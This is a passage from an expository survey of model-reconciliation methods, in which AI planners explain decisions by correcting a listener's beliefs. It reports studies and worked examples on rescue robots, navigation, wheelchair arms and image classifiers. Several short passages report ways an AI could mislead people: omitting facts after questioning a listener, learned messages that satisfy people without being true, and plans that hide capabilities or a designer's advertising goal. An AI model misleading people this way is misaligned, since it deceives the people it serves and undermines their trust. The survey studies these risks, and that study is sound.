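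Testing an explanation on every possible model would be slow, but two models are enough. In the most permissive one, every uncertain fact takes the value that makes the goal easier to reach, so the driver would think that both the bridge and the tunnel are open. In the strictest one, every uncertain fact takes the opposite value. After adding the corrections to both models, the program checks that no plan beats π in the permissive model, so none beats it in any other. It also checks that π works in the strict model, so it works in all of them.

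With 16 possible models, the search for a conformant explanation took 291.88 seconds, while searching each model separately took 936.30 seconds in total. With only two models, the conformant search was no faster (11.11 seconds against 10.95). The separate searches solve an easier problem, since each explanation has to work for only one model.

The same method can produce one explanation for several people. The program treats a fact as certain if it is in everyone's mental model and as uncertain if it is in only some of them. In a second rescue example, a commander outside the building and a colleague inside it expect different plans, and three corrections satisfy both. Only the colleague needs one of the three, so the commander hears something they already know.

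The AI can avoid this kind of repetition by asking questions. A conditional explanation is a branching script in which the AI asks whether the listener believes something and uses the answer to choose what to tell them. If the app first asks the driver whether he thinks the tunnel is open, there is a 70 percent chance that it then needs to mention only the bridge. On average it gives 1.3 corrections instead of two, but the question brings the exchange to 2.3 parts, which makes it slightly longer overall. Questions save more when one answer can make much of the explanation unnecessary. In another exchange from the rescue example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a passage has collapsed. She does, so the plan already looks optimal to her and she needs no explanation.

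To produce an anytime explanation, the program guesses the uncertain facts, looks for any explanation that works under those guesses, and only then asks the listener whether the guesses are right. If some are wrong, it uses the answers to continue the search.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on ten problems from each of three domains, with three uncertain facts and therefore eight possible models per problem. These are the averages:

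| | BlocksWorld | Logistics | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformant: corrections | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Conformant: seconds | 144 | 537 | 80 |
| Conditional: questions | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Conditional: corrections | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Conditional: seconds | 255 | 596 | 310 |
| Anytime: questions | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Anytime: corrections | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Anytime: seconds | 20 | 23 | 16 |

Of the 112 corrections in the conformant explanations, 51 concerned facts that the listener might already have had right. Asking the listener questions first reduced the corrections from 3.7 to 3.0 per problem, but it added 1.6 questions and took about 50% more computing time. The anytime search was by far the fastest, but its explanations varied in quality. On one BlocksWorld problem, it gave nine corrections where the conformant explanation needed two.

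The simulated listeners in these tests answered every question correctly, and their true mental model was always one of the eight that the program considered. The results therefore show the drawbacks of being uncertain about a listener, but not those of being wrong about one. Sreedharan and colleagues also acknowledge an ethical problem with questioning the listener before explaining, because the AI uses the answers to work out what it can leave unsaid, which could count as lying by omission.

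*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) applies the same idea to logic. It treats the AI's own knowledge as certain and represents the AI's view of the listener's beliefs as a probability distribution. An explanation lists which statements to add to the listener's beliefs and which to remove.

### Listeners who see less detail

So far, the AI and the listener have described the task in the same terms, but many listeners think about it in less detail. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) represents such a listener with a simplified copy of the AI's model that lacks some kinds of fact. The possible simplifications form a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and the simplest version at the top, and each step up removes one kind of fact.

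In their example, a Mars rover has to sample a rock, which it can do only if its battery is more than 75 percent full. It plans to drive to its lander, recharge and then go to the rock. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The program doesn't know which details the operator is missing, but it can infer from the question that the direct route must work in the operator's model. It can therefore discard every version of that model in which the route fails.

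The program only has to consider the least detailed of the remaining versions. Extra detail adds conditions, and conditions can only rule plans out, so an explanation that rules out the direct route for the least informed possible listener also rules it out for everyone who knows more. Here the program only needs to explain the 75 percent requirement, not the rover's other battery thresholds or its storage capacity.

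A question can also reveal how expert the listener is. Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated this with a Fetch robot putting away groceries, which needed a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't shelve the jar itself, and the explanation is that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar low down, and the explanation is that this grip would make the arm hit the table.

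The program only has to defeat the foils that the listener names, so deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, a lower complexity class than the original problem's Σ₂ᵖ. A greedy method that repeatedly picks the detail that defeats the most remaining foils for its length works well. On Rover problems with four foils, it took 49 seconds on average and made 11.4 changes to the listener's model, while an exhaustive search took 204 seconds and made 10.9. Revealing all the hidden details would have required about 193 changes.

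All of this assumes that the listener's model is simplified but not mistaken, so it still allows every plan that works in the full model. The assumption fails for the commander who thinks a clear passage is blocked, because the robot's plan doesn't work in her model.

### Learning which explanations work

An AI may not know what form the listener's beliefs take. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this case that learns which messages stop people from being puzzled, without representing what those people believe. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot takes fragile boxes to an inspection station, where it also recharges. A new employee sees the robot detour there with a full battery and doesn't know why.

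The program has a fixed list of messages it could give. During training, people read some of them, watch the robot, and mark whether each of its steps makes sense. A classifier learns from their answers to predict whether a given step will make sense to someone who has read a given set of messages. To explain a new run, the program chooses the messages that minimise

the cost of the messages + α × the number of steps that people should still find puzzling,

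where α controls how much a puzzling step counts compared with a longer explanation.

The researchers recruited 45 people online and excluded seven who had found nothing puzzling before any explanation. The classifier scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests it on answers held back from its training. A minimally complete explanation has to include both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The classifier predicted that the rule about inspection would be enough, presumably because people who know the rule can infer from the detour that the box is fragile. The earlier model-based searches would miss this shorter explanation because they don't allow for a listener who learns from the robot's behaviour.

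The participants were unusually alike because they had all read the same facts about the robot and taken a short test on them. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that a new user will resemble the earlier ones, and suggest training a separate classifier for each type of user. They also point out that the method doesn't require the messages to be true. It learns which messages satisfy people, and a false one might satisfy them equally well.

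### Inferring beliefs from an argument

In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) infer a listener's beliefs from the arguments the two sides exchange. Their program, Persona, starts by giving every possible mental model the same probability. After each argument, Persona estimates the probability p that the listener assigns to that argument. It then rescales the models' probabilities so that those in which the argument's premises are true total p and the others total 1 − p, keeping the proportions within each group the same.

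Their worked example has eight possible models, each with a probability of 0.125. The AI makes an argument that holds in two of them, and the listener reports a confidence of 0.6. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so the program uses a curve with two adjustable settings to convert this figure to 0.67. The probability of each model that fits the argument rises to 0.335, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055. The listener replies with a counterargument that has a probability of 0.9 and holds in two of those six models. Their probabilities rise to 0.45 each, and those of the two models that fit the AI's argument drop to 0.038 each.

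The newest argument therefore always has the probability the listener has just given it, regardless of what they said before. This suits people who change their minds during a conversation, but one careless answer can overturn the estimate.

Tang and colleagues tested Persona on data from 184 people who argued with an AI assistant about whether a fictional venue was right for a company event. After each round, the participants ranked four views of the venue, and the researchers checked how closely Persona's ranking matched theirs. Persona did significantly better than two earlier argument-based methods in every round. It also did significantly better than the same updating rule without the curve in rounds two to four, but not in round five. The two versions did not differ significantly at estimating belief in individual arguments. Most of the benefit seems to come from the updating rule,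 with little from fitting the curve to each person.

Participants chose their counterarguments from three options, so the program never had to interpret free text. It is also hard to know what a confidence rating measures. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, treats the rating as trust in the AI's argument. Someone who trusts the AI may rate an argument highly without absorbing its premises, and the program would then overestimate what they know. Tang and colleagues plan to use the estimated beliefs to generate more persuasive arguments, a use that a later section examines.

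### A language model that guesses the difference

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guess where the user and the robot disagree. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, the question shows what they expect of it. Someone who asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup expects it to know about such a cup and to be able to pick it up. The system looks for the expectation that fails, without building a full model of what the user believes.

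It makes up to four searches, with the language model matching the user's words to the robot's internal labels:

1. Is the object in the robot's general database? If not, the robot doesn't know this kind of object.
2. Is the action possible right now? If so, there is no disagreement, and the robot explains that it can do what the user wants.
3. Is the object in the robot's current picture of the scene? If not, the robot hasn't located it.
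4. Is the action on the robot's list of blocked actions? If so, the explanation is the missing precondition, for example that the robot must be holding a bottle before it can pour. If not, nobody has trained the robot to do it.

The robot may be the one that is wrong, so the user can also correct it, as the next section describes.

Besch and colleagues built 40 test episodes from photographs of household and office scenes and ran each three times. The system always explained correctly whether an object was missing from the robot's picture of the scene. It was right 78.79 percent of the time about missing preconditions and 78.12 percent when suggesting how to recover from failing to locate an object. The same model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it had only the photograph and some general background, so the explanations depend on the robot's internal information.

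Many of the errors came from the labels. The robot's name for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes interpreted this as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual labels raised accuracy on preconditions to 92.42 percent. In an early trial, the model inferred that a "greenish mug" was present because the robot had located a green apple. The model was fairly small, at 24 billion parameters, and a stronger one might avoid both mistakes.

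The precondition results come from only 11 episodes. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers. They agreed closely, but neither was independent. The scores measure whether an explanation matched the one the researchers expected. The researchers have not yet run a user study, so the scores don't show whether the system identified what a real user believed.

### Declining to model the recipient

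In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (August 2026), Bishop, Stull and colleagues aim to help a worker hand over an unfinished job, as nurses do at the end of a shift. They reject estimating the recipient's beliefs, at least for this kind of task, because a model of the recipient would rest on an estimate that they argue nobody could verify. The next worker may not have been chosen yet, their knowledge is unknown, and they can't answer questions before the report has to be written.

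The system reconciles an automatic log of events with the outgoing worker's notes, both of which it can check. It turns them into lists of facts, records where each fact came from, flags contradictions, and removes facts that later events have made outdated. A language model then writes the report.

Bishop and colleagues tested the system with 13 people who spent ten minutes running errands for patients in a video game and then wrote notes for a successor. They estimated how much searching each report would save the successor and how much cost its errors would add. The system's reports saved a median of 549 cost units, compared with 159 for the players' own notes, and their errors added 46 units instead of 136. When the same language model received the log and the notes directly, its reports saved about as much searching, but their errors added 180 units. A newer reasoning model did well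 without the extra structure, so the advantage from that structure may not last.

The scoring still assumes that the recipient has an empty mental model, because it measures how much searching a report would save someone who starts with no information. That is a sensible default for a stranger, but a report written this way will tell an experienced colleague a lot that they already know. Nobody took over the game after reading one of the reports, so the study doesn't show whether the default suits real successors.

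The objection is strong when the recipient is absent, and much weaker for a wheelchair user who has just asked a question. Even then, several beliefs may explain the question equally well. Gurney and Marsella (2026) make a similar point in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, their formal account of how people work out what others believe. High confidence can mean that someone's behaviour makes sense without meaning that only one explanation of it is right. But a listener who is present can expose a wrong estimate. If the app mentions only the bridge and the driver asks about the tunnel, the question shows what the app's estimate was missing.

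## When the AI should change its plan or its own model

In the methods described so far, the AI keeps its plan and tries to change what the listener believes. It can also choose a plan that the listener already finds sensible, or revise its own model when the listener is right.

### Trading a better plan for a shorter explanation

An explicable plan looks best in the listener's mental model, so it needs no explanation. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors and steering allow manoeuvres that a passenger would consider reckless. The car could explain its abilities, or it could drive the way the passenger expects and give up some of the benefit of those abilities.

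Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, combined these options in one calculation. Their planner chooses a plan π and a model update E together. The plan has to work in the AI's model R and be optimal in the updated mental model H + E. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the planner picks the one with the lowest value of

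|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C\*(R)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is the cost of π minus the cost of the AI's best plan. The weight α is the number of corrections the AI would make to reduce the plan cost by one unit.

In their demonstration, a rescue robot's commander expects it to take a route that is now blocked. The robot cannot carry out that plan, so none of its available plans is fully explicable. It can clear rubble from a corridor and go that way, which is slow but requires only one correction, that the expected route is blocked. It can also use a passage that opened when walls collapsed, which is quicker but requires three corrections. The robot clears the rubble when α is low and takes the new passage when α is high.

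Chakraborti and colleagues also report averages for three types of plan in a similar task. The averages come from different sets of maps, but treating the plan types as options in a single problem shows how the best choice changes with α.

| | Corrections | Plan cost | Extra cost | Total, α = 0.1 | Total, α = 0.3 | Total, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 6.3 |
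| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 2.8 |
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The explicable plan is best when α is below about 0.13, the point where 10.5α = 1 + 3α. The compromise is best from there up to an α of 0.5, where 1 + 3α = 2.5. Above 0.5, the robot should follow its own optimal plan and explain it.

Choosing the plan and the explanation together can help even when the AI considers only optimal plans. If several plans are equally good, the AI can pick the one that is easiest to explain, whereas the 2017 search had to explain whichever plan it was given. But choosing them together can take a long time to compute. On six problems with ten differences between the models, an approximate version of the planner took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes. It does this work before acting, so the listener doesn't have to wait after asking a question.

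Chakraborti and colleagues asked 27 people to judge whether routes were optimal, and let them give up a few points for an explanation. People requested explanations much less often when the route was explicable, but still requested them almost a third of the time, perhaps because people are imperfect planners and may doubt a plan that is optimal by their own map. Compromise plans prompted about as many requests as the robot's optimal plans, since both look suboptimal until the robot explains them. A compromise therefore shortens the explanation without making the listener less likely to ask for one. This comparison rests on only 12 responses to compromise plans and 13 to explicable ones.

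The robot can also explain some things through its actions. In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planner that takes into account what an observer will learn by watching. If the commander thinks a door is locked and sees the robot open it, the robot doesn't need to mention the door.

### What an explicable plan hides

An explicable plan leaves all of the listener's false beliefs in place. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a Mars rover has been upgraded and can photograph a site without first collecting samples. An observer who knows only the old, cautious procedure expects it to sample the soil, send the data, empty its store, sample the rock, send that data, and then take the picture. If the rover does all this to avoid giving the observer up to six corrections, it takes six steps instead of one, and the observer sees what looks like good evidence for the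 old procedure.

This matters most when the user and the AI will work together again. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) found that people revise their expectations of a robot as they watch it act, and *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of interpretable robot behaviour, suggests that a robot may have less need to behave explicably once people are used to its quirks. But people can't get used to quirks they never see. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with new software reveal a few new abilities at a time and otherwise behave as before.

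A user can also be wrong about the AI's goal and still agree with its plan, because different goals can have the same best plan. Suppose the navigation app chooses routes that pass a sponsor's petrol stations, while the driver thinks it chooses the fastest. If the ring road is the fastest route and also passes the stations, the app has nothing to explain by the standard definition, which checks only whether the plan is optimal in the driver's mental model. The driver can discover the mistake only when the sponsor's route and the fastest one differ, and he may not notice even then.

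*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025), a dissertation at Colorado State University, studies a case like this, in which a robot has to reach a flag and its designer wants the operator to see some adverts. The designer places boxes and sets the direction the robot faces at the start so that its best route passes the adverts. The robot can truthfully explain that it is too wide for the other gap, but that doesn't explain why the gap is so narrow. Caglar's method adds the designer's goal to the explanation and identifies which features of the starting setup would have to change for the best route to avoid the adverts.

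In a study with 120 participants, those who learned the designer's goal as well as the robot's reasons reported more trust in both the robot and the designer. They were also less likely to avoid the adverts, even though watching them took extra time. In scenarios with two routes, they chose the advert-free one 18.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for people who heard only the robot's reasons. Some of their comments suggest they thought their task was to help the designer. Caglar also thinks the time saved by avoiding the adverts was too small to motivate people. Revealing the hidden goal improved some participants' understanding without leading them to act in their own interest. A later section covers systems that mislead people deliberately.

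### When the AI's model is wrong

Suppose the bridge reopened an hour ago but the app's map still shows it as closed. The driver asks why he can't use the bridge, and the app replies that it is closed. This explanation is complete by definition and as short as possible, but it is false. If the driver believes it, he replaces a true belief with a false one and takes the slower route. Completeness and monotonicity are defined relative to the AI's model, so neither guarantees that an explanation is true. Caglar notes that earlier work on model reconciliation assumes that the robot has the true model and so never needs to change its plan, though his own objection is that this gives users no way to influence the outcome.

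Still, an explanation of this kind names the disputed fact, so the driver can reply that he has just crossed the bridge. He couldn't do that if the app had reported only that the ring road had the lowest expected travel time. But a minimal explanation names as few facts as possible, so it gives him little chance to find the app's other mistakes.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) uses a logic that separates what is true from what the AI believes. The logic represents the AI's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, and the AI believes whatever holds in all of them. The real world doesn't have to be in the set, so the AI can be certain of something false. A plan may then reach its goal in reality without the AI believing it will. The user can fix this by correcting the AI's beliefs or by suggesting different actions, including ones that gather information.

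Belle uses the user's knowledge as a stand-in for the real world when deciding what is true, which reverses the original assumption. This would help the driver who has just crossed the bridge but harm the one who hasn't heard about a real closure.

### Reconciliation in both directions

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume that either the person or the robot starts out right. Each has a set of facts about the task, the environment, and the other's abilities and preferences, and uses it to plan and to predict what the other will do. The aim is for them to exchange information until each one's predictions are close enough to what the other actually plans to do.

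Either side can start the process. The person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can notice that the person has done something unexpected. In the second case, the robot states what it expected and what it saw, and asks the person to clear up the difference. Then:

1. A language model reads the person's words and decides whether the robot or the person lacks information, and which facts would fill the gap.
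2. If the robot lacks information, another language model updates its planning model, and the robot explains the change.
3. If the person lacks information, the robot tells them the missing facts.
4. The person restates what the robot has told them, to check that they have understood.

The last step guards against the robot updating only its estimate of the person's beliefs.

Moorman and colleagues have proposed an experiment but not reported results. A person and a robot would host a dinner party together, choosing a dish, cooking, setting the table and loading the dishwasher. Each would start with some of the relevant facts, and the researchers would count the facts on which the person's model still differed from the robot's and from the truth. They define the truth as all the facts given to either side, so the initial models may be incomplete but are never wrong. The experiment could therefore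 test whether the two can pool what they know, but not whether the system can tell who is mistaken.

The stated aim has a similar weakness, because two partners who share a false belief may predict each other perfectly. The framework also relies on a language model to judge whose information is missing, and the proposed experiment would not test that judgment on contradictory claims. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair-mounted arm deals with a narrower case, in which the user helps the robot recover when it fails to locate an object.

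### Warning people before they fail

Moorman and colleagues' robot reacts to something the person has already done. Caglar describes an assistant that tries to step in earlier. The assistant uses a person's first few actions to estimate the probability that they are following a plan that works in their own model but fails in the assistant's. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections that would rule out all such plans.

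In the dissertation's example, a cook can use either of two ovens but doesn't know that oil has spilled in front of the right-hand one. A one-way door leads to that side of the kitchen. If the assistant waits until the cook has gone through, it can still prevent a fall, but the cook can no longer reach the other oven. The assistant should therefore compare the penalty for giving a warning with the expected penalty for waiting. Suppose a warning has a penalty of 1, a failure has a penalty of 10, and the cook at the door is 40 percent likely to be heading for the right-hand oven. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the assistant should warn the cook at the door. An assistant that warned only when failure was more likely than success would stay silent at that point.

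Caglar tested both rules on simulated people, with 25 pairs of models in each of four planning domains. With an optimal planner, the assistant warned people too late in 72 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the domain, when it used the rule based on probability alone. With the rule based on expected cost, it was never too late. But those warnings came early, after an average of 0.5 to 2.9 steps, when the failures would have come after 3.4 to 7.0. Caglar doesn't report how often either rule would lead to an unnecessary warning. The method also assumes that the assistant's model is more accurate than the person's, so if the oil sensor is faulty, the assistant will interrupt a cook who was doing fine.

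### Explanations that offer a way to change the outcome

Sometimes the AI's model is right, but the user wants to change the facts it describes. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, found that explanations telling users what they could change to get a different result were still uncommon in its field. Planning researchers do have a related idea called an excuse, a set of changes to the task or the robot that would make a desired plan possible.

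Caglar combines excuses with model reconciliation. An actionable reconciliation explanation consists of a model update E and a set of permitted changes Z, such that

- the AI's plan is optimal in H + E, so the listener can see why the AI chose it;
- the listener's preferred plan is optimal in both R + Z and H + E + Z, so the changes would work and the listener can see that they would.

For example, a robot takes a long route out of a room when the person expected it to use door B. The door is locked, and the corridor behind it is dark. The person knows the corridor is dark, but doesn't know that the door is locked, or that the robot can't open locked doors or move in the dark. The minimal explanation is that the door is locked and the robot can't open locked doors. The minimal excuse is that the robot could use that route if someone unlocked the door and turned on the lights. Someone who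 heard both would still wonder why the lights mattered, so the combined explanation adds that the robot can't move in the dark. This makes it longer than the explanation and the excuse put together.

A full model patch can always explain an optimal plan, but an actionable explanation may not exist, because sometimes no permitted change would make the listener's plan the best one. For example, if a wall that nobody could move blocked the robot's route, the robot could only explain that the wall was there.

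Caglar compared the three kinds of answer in a study with 90 participants, who watched videos of a robot moving blocks. Participants rated how well they understood how to get the behaviour they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.65 for people given the combined explanation, significantly higher than the 0.47 for excuses and 0.34 for ordinary explanations. The combined explanation was also significantly clearer than an excuse, but not significantly clearer than an ordinary explanation. Trust, satisfaction and workload did not differ significantly. Participants never had to make the robot do anything, so the study measured only whether they felt able to change its behaviour.

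### Who should revise

Whom to believe should depend on the fact in dispute. A rescue robot that has seen a blocked passage has better information about it than a commander with an old blueprint, but the commander may have just heard that the floor in the next corridor is unsafe. Treating either as the expert on everything would get one of these facts wrong. It helps if each side gives the evidence for its belief. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) describes a dialogue in which the listener can answer arguments with counterarguments until they understand the explainer's position. The driver might learn that the app is relying on a notice from this morning, which is weaker evidence than having just crossed the bridge.

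A listener may object to a plan because of what they want rather than what they believe. *Explicability?* contrasts someone who doesn't expect a robot to vacuum at odd hours, perhaps because they have a false belief about its design, with someone who doesn't want it to vacuum while they are asleep. The second person has made no mistake, so the robot should change its plan. The survey warns that the two cases can be hard to tell apart, so the robot may need to ask.

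The AI can also act sensibly without settling who is right. Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if the driver has to turn back, while the ring road takes 34. If p is the probability that the bridge is open, the bridge route is faster on average when 20p + 50(1 − p) < 34, or when p is above about 0.53. The driver's word may well be enough to put p above that. For a rescue robot that could get trapped, with a loss equivalent to 500 minutes instead of 50, p would have to be above 0.97, and the robot should look for more evidence first. The app should be more careful about changing its shared map than about changing one driver's route. A driver who is wrong about the bridge loses 16 minutes compared with the ring road, but a false entry on the map would send other drivers there too.

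## Correcting beliefs outside planning

The methods described so far need a planning model, in which the AI and the listener can disagree about what an action requires or which passage is blocked. But many decisions that puzzle people don't involve plans. A program might conclude that a batch of milk is unsafe, label a photograph of a barn as a flagpole, or retreat its queen during a promising chess attack. An explanation can still start from what the listener believes, but researchers need another way to represent those beliefs and the AI's reasons.

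### Sets of statements

The smallest step away from planning is to let each side hold a set of logical statements. The hitting-set method described earlier already works on such sets, and it doesn't matter to the method whether the statements describe a plan. Let R now be the AI's set of statements, H the listener's, and φ a conclusion that follows from R but not from H. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* defines an explanation as a pair of sets, E⁺ taken from R and E⁻ taken from H, such that

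φ follows from (H ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻.

The listener adds the statements in E⁺, drops those in E⁻, and can then draw the conclusion. The smallest explanation is the one that adds the fewest statements.

The following shop example has the same structure as the paper's, which uses letters. The AI holds three statements: the fridge failed overnight; if the fridge failed, the milk is unsafe; if the fridge failed, the alarm log has an entry. The manager holds two: the fridge did not fail; if the fridge failed, the milk is unsafe. Only the AI can conclude that the milk is unsafe. The explanation adds "the fridge failed overnight" and removes "the fridge did not fail". It leaves out the rule about milk, which the manager already knows, and the rule about the alarm, which the conclusion doesn't need.

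An explanation that ignores the listener, which the paper calls monolithic, would consist of the failure and the rule about milk. It would be one statement longer and wouldn't identify the belief the manager has to give up.

The removal matters because anything follows from a contradiction. If the manager accepted that the fridge had failed but still believed that it hadn't, they could conclude both that the milk was unsafe and that it was safe. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son, 2020) therefore requires the listener's statements to be consistent afterwards. An earlier version of the framework assumed that the AI shared all of the listener's beliefs, so there was nothing to remove.

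Logicians have studied how to accommodate new beliefs since the 1980s, when Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed rules for doing so rationally while keeping as many old beliefs as possible. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that their own method minimises the size of the explanation instead, and does not try to preserve the listener's beliefs. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a decision could be explained by one statement that contradicts ten of the listener's beliefs, or by two statements that contradict none. The method would choose the single statement, although most people would find the pair easier to accept. Real listeners may follow neither principle, since *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) found that people given an explanation mostly change their beliefs more than they need to, as the next section discusses.

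The effect of a statement also depends on whether the listener takes it as a correction or as news. Suppose a caretaker believes that exactly one of two lifts, A and B, is working, and a program tells them that A is working. If the message corrects a belief about an unchanged building, the caretaker should conclude that B is broken. If it reports that an engineer has just repaired A, B may be working too. Logicians call a change of belief "revision" when the world has stayed the same and "update" when the world has changed. A program that simply adds the statement to the caretaker's set of beliefs gets the result for an unchanged building, so it will wrongly predict what the caretaker thinks about B if they take the message as news. Saying "A has just been repaired" would prevent the misunderstanding, but a method that only counts statements does not favour that wording.

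The probabilistic version attaches a weight to each statement, to allow for listeners who are fairly sure but not certain. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements that hold in it. The manager might give a weight of 2 to "the fridge did not fail" and 3 to the rule about milk.

| Situation | Total weight | e to that power |
|---|---|---|
| fridge failed, milk unsafe | 3 | 20.1 |
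| fridge failed, milk safe | 0 | 1.0 |
| fridge worked, milk unsafe | 5 | 148.4 |
| fridge worked, milk safe | 5 | 148.4 |

The manager's probability that the milk is unsafe is (20.1 + 148.4) / 317.9, or 0.53, which is close to a half because the manager's statements have no bearing on the milk if the fridge worked. Once the manager accepts the failure as certain, only the top two rows remain, and the probability rises to 20.1 / 21.1, or 0.95. With finite weights, no situation has a probability of exactly zero. This avoids the problem with Harding and colleagues' listener, who could never recover from being certain and wrong.

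The evidence for the logical methods comes from computational tests rather than studies of people. In addition to planning problems, Vasileiou and colleagues used 12 problems from competitions for programs that solve logical formulas. They created listeners by deleting between 10 and 40 percent of the AI's statements and making a similar share too strong, such as by changing "A or B or C" to "A or B". Their program found an explanation within 25 minutes in 46 of the 48 tests. The explanations ranged from three statements to 708. The longest took only 92 seconds to compute, but no listener could absorb it. When a listener lacks many of the AI's statements, even the smallest correction may be far too long to be useful.

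### Teaching by example

A neural network that classifies images has no list of statements from which to draw a correction. People can still learn what it will do from well-chosen examples. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, choose the examples by simulating a learner. If d is an image, y is the label the AI gave it, and T is a set of examples, then

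the probability of choosing T is proportional to P(y | d, T),

where P(y | d, T) is the probability that the simulated learner, having seen T, would give d the same label as the AI. The method favours examples that would lead the learner to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

In an invented example, an AI labels a picture of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". The learner thinks the AI labels pictures either by their largest object, with probability 0.9, or by tall thin shapes, with probability 0.1. Only the thin-shape rule would produce this label. A picture of a flagpole against an empty sky fits both rules equally well. A picture of a small pole in front of a large building, labelled "flagpole", has a probability of 0.1 under the largest-object rule and 0.9 under the thin-shape rule.

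| Examples | Support for "largest object" | Support for "thin shapes" | Learner's probability of "flagpole" | Chance of choosing this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pole against the sky | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| one pole in front of a building | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| two poles in front of buildings | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

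The learner's probability is the support for "thin shapes" divided by the total support for both rules. The last column shows each of these probabilities divided by their sum, 1.5. If the learner had begun with no preference between the rules, the chances in that column would be 0.21, 0.38 and 0.41, so the choice of examples would matter much less. No examples would help a learner who had ruled out thin shapes altogether.

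In the study, the simulated learner was a neural network almost identical to the one the researchers wanted to explain, with a new final layer that let it learn from a few examples, so their estimate of the listener was close to a copy of the AI. Yang and colleagues found that people and the simulated learner had trouble with the same categories. This match did not hold for images that the AI got wrong in categories it usually gets right, which are the cases where a person's expectations most need correcting.

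They applied the same method to single pixels. This produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's decision. For the barn image, for example, the map emphasised the weathervane more than the building.

The 631 participants each saw about 150 images and predicted which of two labels the AI had chosen. The researchers had picked the images so that the AI was wrong on two-thirds of them. People who received no explanation tended to assume that the AI would choose the same label they would. The researchers mainly compared 76 of these people with 66 who received helpful examples and saliency maps.

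| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct predictions overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The explanations made people expect more mistakes from the AI, even on images it got right, so the overall gain depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had been right on nine images out of ten, and people had been as accurate as before on the images it got right and on those it got wrong, the explanations would have lowered their overall score from 80 percent to 75. At those rates, explanations raise the score only if the AI is right less than about 64 percent of the time.

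The improvement in spotting errors came from the maps. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. So the examples did little to correct false expectations, though they strengthened correct ones. Participants in a second study preferred the helpful examples, but only slightly over random ones.

### Concepts the listener lacks

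These corrections all use ideas the listener already has, but an AI that plays a game better than any human may rely on patterns people have never noticed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without studying human games. They then tried to teach the patterns to four grandmasters.

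AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers v. If z is the network's activity in some position, v · z measures how strongly the concept is present there. To find a concept, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a v that made v · z higher in the preferred continuation at every step. They chose a v with mostly zeros so that it would contain as little irrelevant information as possible. They also reversed the comparison to look for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.

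Most directions found this way are of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it could learn the concept. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
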